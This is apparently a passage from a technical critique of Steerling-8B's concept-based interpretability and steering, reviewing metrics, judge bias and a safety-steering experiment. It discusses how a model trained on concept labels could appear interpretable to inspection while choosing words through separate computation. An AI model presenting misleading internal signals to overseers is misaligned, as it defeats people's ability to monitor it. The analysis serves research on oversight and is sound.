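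The final model had a lower quality score than the short run with steering phases. Both runs had these phases near the start, so the much longer ordinary training that followed in the final run may have undone some of their effect. The different data could also explain the lower score.

Steering the final model scored 1.148 overall, about the same as prompting the pretrained model (1.156). Madsen and colleagues don't report how well prompting works after mid-training, which also improved the model's general abilities, so it isn't clear that steering has caught up with prompting.

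Averages can also hide complete failures. Suppose half of the samples score 2 for concept and the other half score 0, and all score 1 for quality. Both averages are 1, so their harmonic mean is also 1. Computing the harmonic mean for each sample before averaging gives 0.67, because every failed sample counts as zero. Madsen and colleagues also report this stricter figure, which rose from 0.843 after pretraining to 0.963 after mid-training but remained about 0.18 below the harmonic mean of the averages. Steering improved on average but seems to have stayed about as uneven. Madsen and colleagues say that the model now activates the target concept after one injection of the vector, but they don't give a new count of silent concepts.

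### What "concept contribution" counts

Madsen and colleagues also use measures that require no steering. *Concept contribution* is meant to show how much of a prediction passes through the concept module. For a single token, it is

$$\frac{C_{\text{labelled}}+C_{\text{unsupervised}}}{C_{\text{labelled}}+C_{\text{unsupervised}}+C_{\text{residual}}} ,$$

where each $C$ is the absolute value of what the labelled concepts, the unsupervised units or the residual add to the token's logit. The average was 0.876 after mid-training and 0.893 after the model learned to follow instructions.

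The numerator includes the unsupervised units, so the concept contribution score could be 0.876 even if the labelled concepts contributed nothing. When Madsen and colleagues stored the vectors of the unsupervised units in compressed form, the score in a test model fell from about 0.90 to 0.80, although they had not changed the labelled concepts, whose vectors matched their names as well as before.

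Guide Labs' release post has the same ambiguity. It argues that if predictions flow through concepts, editing the concepts will change what the model does. As evidence, it reports that the concept module supplies over 84% of the contribution, and that removing the residual from the trained model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the post counts concepts that are "supervised or discovered", and the discovered ones are the unsupervised units. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some of what these units have learned, including British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. Such features help predict text, but they aren't evidence that a neuron labelled "sport" has any influence.

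Using absolute values also counts contributions that cancel out. Suppose the labelled concepts add 10 to a token's logit, the unsupervised units subtract 10, and the residual adds 2. The concept contribution is 20/22, or 91%, although the final logit is 2, the same as with the residual alone. A concept that added 5 to every token's logit would also count, even though the probabilities would not change, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

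It would be more informative to remove the labelled concepts alone, then the unsupervised units alone, and measure the change in the predicted probabilities each time. Removing the labelled concepts would give an estimate of how much the model relies on them.

### What "known concept alignment" compares

*Known concept alignment*, introduced earlier, does concern the labelled concepts. It rates how well the tokens that a concept's vector promotes match the concept's name. After mid-training, the average rating from the judge, Mistral, was 3.77 out of 5, close to the 4 specified for tokens that mostly represent the concept.

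This is good evidence that many of the vectors promote suitable words, but it doesn't show whether the neurons activate at the right time or strongly enough to affect the text. With teacher forcing, a vector can learn the vocabulary of sport from the labels even if its neuron detects stadiums instead or never activates. The measure also suits topics better than tones, because a topic like "orbital mechanics" has a characteristic vocabulary, while a "matter-of-fact" passage can use almost any words.

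Madsen and colleagues report no ratings for mismatched names. To check how generous Mistral's ratings are, they could pair each list of tokens with the name of a related concept and have Mistral rate the new pairs.

### Judges that share the labels' mistakes

A classifier used to judge generated text can repeat the model's mistakes. Sun and colleagues' classifier sorts text into the dataset's own classes. They probably trained it on the same labels as the neurons, in which case it would have learned the same errors. If the "sport" labels actually marked text about stadiums, for example, the neuron would produce text about stadiums and the classifier would count it as sport.

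In Steerling-8B, Mistral wrote the tags and concept names that the labels derive from, and it also judges alignment and steering. Because it is given each concept's name, it can catch some labelling mistakes. If a calculus concept had collected many passages about Python, steering towards "calculus" would produce code, and Mistral would probably give it a low rating. But if Mistral mistook blunt criticism for sarcasm, it would tag blunt reviews as sarcastic, the model would learn to write such reviews when steered towards sarcasm, and Mistral would rate them as successes.

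People could check for this by reading a sample of steered texts without knowing the target concept and choosing it from a list that includes close alternatives. If the target were "sarcasm", the list would have to include "blunt criticism".

### Training a model to look interpretable

A more general objection applies to every model trained on concept labels. People inspect concept activations to find out what drives a model's output. If the model is trained to make its activations match the labels, a good match shows that the training worked, but it no longer shows that the model uses those concepts to choose its words. The model could produce the expected activations and choose its words through a separate computation. It would then look interpretable even though its concepts had little effect on the text.

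This can happen in practice. Without adversarial training, Sun and colleagues' DBpedia generator had nearly perfect concept activations and little control.

Guide Labs' reply is that the design puts the concepts on the path to the output. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* contrasts this with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the hidden states of a finished model. A probe can detect information that the model never uses to generate text. In Steerling-8B, each logit is a sum, and the share due to concept $c$ is exactly

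$$\phi_c(y) = k_c\,K_c^\top W_y .$$

Suppose the "customer complaints" neuron has an activation of 0.8, and its vector adds 2.5 to the logit of "refund" at an activation of 1. The concept then contributes 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 to the logit. Removing that term and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the logit by exactly 2.0, which makes "refund" about 7.4 times less likely relative to a word the concept doesn't affect. Finding this effect doesn't require estimation or training another model.

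The reply answers an important part of the objection. If a concept has a convincing activation but no influence on the next token, a user can see that its share is close to zero. But calculating the share doesn't make it large. Sun and colleagues' generator also computes each logit as an exact sum, with or without adversarial training, and the version trained without it still didn't control the text well.

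In Steerling-8B, the sum is exact partly because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. If someone replaced every concept vector with random numbers, the residual would change to compensate and the shares would still add up. An exact sum is therefore not evidence that the concepts are meaningful. Madsen and colleagues accept this distinction. They call an attribution *causally faithful* if it correctly predicts the effect of changing a variable, and *semantically faithful* if the variable's name also describes what it encodes. Their example is a "sports" concept that also encodes information about gender, which makes its name incomplete even though its share can be exact.

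The calculation also holds everything else fixed. If the unsupervised units carry the same information about complaints, they will keep promoting "refund" after the user switches the labelled concept off. And the shares apply to one position at a time. Each changed word alters the hidden states that follow, so we can't predict the whole reply from the shares at the first word.

The shares also don't explain why a concept was active. The concept neurons receive a hidden state that the earlier layers have computed, and that state may already contain most of what determines the next word. The share shows how "customer complaints" affected the choice of "refund", but the reason the model took the message for a complaint lies in those layers. Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

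Guide Labs has shown that changing many concepts together can substantially alter the model's behaviour. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), it tested harmful requests on the base version of Steerling-8B, suppressing concepts active in harmful replies and copying in the activation pattern from the sentence "I cannot help with that." The share of requests that produced harmful output fell from 80% to 29%.

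This is evidence that the concepts affect the model's text. It is much weaker evidence that any one label is right, because copying a whole pattern can work even if many of the labels are wrong. The post also gives no results for harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Guide Labs acknowledges that the method's effectiveness "depends on concept quality", which testing one concept at a time would measure better.

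### Control without concept labels

A model's predictions can depend on concept units trained without concept labels. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, attached small layers of such units to existing language models and trained them only on the final task, with extra losses to discourage redundant units. They named the units afterwards, using typical phrases for each unit and a language model's suggestions.

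Ranjbar and colleagues test whether a prediction relies on these units by switching off the ones that support it most and comparing the effect with that of switching off the same number of randomly chosen units. Some difference is almost inevitable, because they choose the first group for its influence. A large difference still shows that a few units matter to the prediction.

Ranjbar and colleagues' closest test to text generation used Qwen, a next-token prediction model, to fill in a missing verb from its whole vocabulary. The version with concept units ranked the right verbs less well than a matching version without them, but switching off the most supportive units had a much stronger effect than switching off random ones. Ranjbar and colleagues say the experiment isn't meant to solve open-ended generation. It also doesn't compare sources of labels.

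A unit's influence over the output seems to come from how the rest of the model uses the unit, not from its label. Adversarial training changed that use in Sun and colleagues' generator. Labels let people choose the unit's meaning before training and test afterwards whether the model learned it.

Researchers could use the same labels to compute steering vectors for an ordinary model trained on the same text as Steerling-8B, to test whether building labels into training also improves steering. If steering worked no better in Steerling-8B, the concept module would have added little control, though it might still help explain predictions.
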